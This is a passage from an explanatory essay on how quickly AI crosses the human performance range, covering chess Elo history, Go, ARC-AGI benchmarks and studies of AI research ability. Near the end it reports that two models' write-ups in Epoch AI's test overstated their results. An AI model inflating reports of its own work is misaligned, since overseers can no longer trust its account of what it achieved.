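Exam results also suggest a wider range. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs for each tenfold gain in effective compute, 6.5 SDs would take 5.4 tenfold gains, or a factor of about 260,000. Greenblatt's rate is very uncertain, so this estimate is no more reliable than the figure of 36. But with estimates ranging from 6 to 260,000, we can't conclude that crossing the human range takes only a small increase in effective compute.

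### How long the crossings took in games

How fast AI crosses the human range depends on two things:

crossing time = width of the human range / pace of progress

Chess is the best-documented case. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points for each point the opponent scores. Beginners are rated about 800. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached that level in 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. The 1957 date comes from a graph with no stated source, and another graph would put it several years earlier.

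Over those 49 years programs gained about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, so the pace after 2006 was about 47 points a year. Progress was about as fast beyond the human range as within it. Chess programs took so long to cross the human range because champions are rated more than 2,000 points above beginners.

AI Impacts made similar estimates for Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and the strategy video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). It also published summaries for draughts and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs (AI Impacts, 2020).

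| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

These times depend heavily on which start and end points are chosen. In September 2015 no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game, as far as Alexander knew at the time, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Go programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to champion, but only about six months to go from their first win against a professional to beating one of the best players in the world. An employer who cared only about professional-level work would have had very little warning.

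Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, considers why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points when their hardware doubles in speed. If hardware doubled every 18 months, 49 years would bring about 33 doublings, worth between 980 and 1,960 of the 2,100 points. For human brains, Grace roughly calculates that a doubling in size is worth about 300 points, assuming that brain size has an SD of 10% and a correlation of one-third with intelligence, so that a doubling adds about 2 SDs of intelligence. A program that gained 300 points per hardware doubling would need only seven doublings, or about ten years, to cross the same 2,100 points.

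The human range spans the same number of Elo points in both cases and only the pace differs, so we can't tell from the crossing time alone whether the range is wide. Chess AI took 49 years to cross the human range, which shows that AI doesn't always cross it quickly. But an AI system built by other methods, or with a rapidly growing budget, may still do so.

### Crossings that take months

Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. He thinks AI arguably reached the lower level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, which came out in 2024. About two years later, AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This progress was far slower than the overnight crossing in Alexander's example, but far faster than AI's progress through the human range in chess.

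Tests of unfamiliar puzzles show a similar pace. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the benchmark's tasks in May 2025, a score the paper treats as noise. By November 2026, about 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize.

ARC-AGI-3, the next version, comes closer to measuring learning ability rather than practised skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. Their score depends on how many moves they need compared with people who are also playing for the first time. In the foundation's tests, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize verified the first score of 100%, again by GPT-6.2 Astra.

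That perfect score came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard software, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Even so, AI scores rose from almost zero to these levels in eight months.

Much of this eight-month rise may have taken place below the level of a typical person, since a score near zero is below nearly everyone who can play the games at all, and 100% means matching a human baseline. The rise therefore doesn't show that AI crossed the human range in eight months. The period also starts with low scores because researchers publish a new benchmark when the best models still fail it.

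Developers can also speed a model's passage through the human range on a particular test by training for that test. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. A model can invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and learn from the correct ones. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. The benchmark's designers tried to make such training harder in ARC-AGI-3 by requiring each game to differ from the others and from existing video games.

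AI's progress across ordinary work looks fast but smooth. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports on a study led by Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens at MIT, which covered thousands of real tasks from the US economy and found that AI's abilities rose steadily, without sudden surges. If AI crosses the human range at different times on different tasks, its average performance over thousands of them will rise gradually even if each crossing is quick.

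### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI research matters most for forecasts like Greenblatt's, and the evidence there is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model or the expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

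At that rate, a model would have matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. Even a wide human range can matter little when progress is this fast. If the best researchers are ten times as efficient as the weakest, a gap like the one between the most and least productive scientists in Shockley's laboratories, AI would go from matching the weakest to matching the best in ten months. A hundredfold range would take 20 months.

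Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested a different part of the work: whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

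The two results are compatible, because choosing good experiments for a given problem is a different skill from finding a new idea. An AI system can surpass the best people at one while falling well short at the other, so a single date for crossing the human range in AI research would be misleading. Epoch AI's comparison is also demanding, because it uses a human method that Epoch AI picked afterwards for its success. Most researchers who set out to invent something as good would probably fail, so a model that achieves 15% of that method's gain may be well inside the human range.
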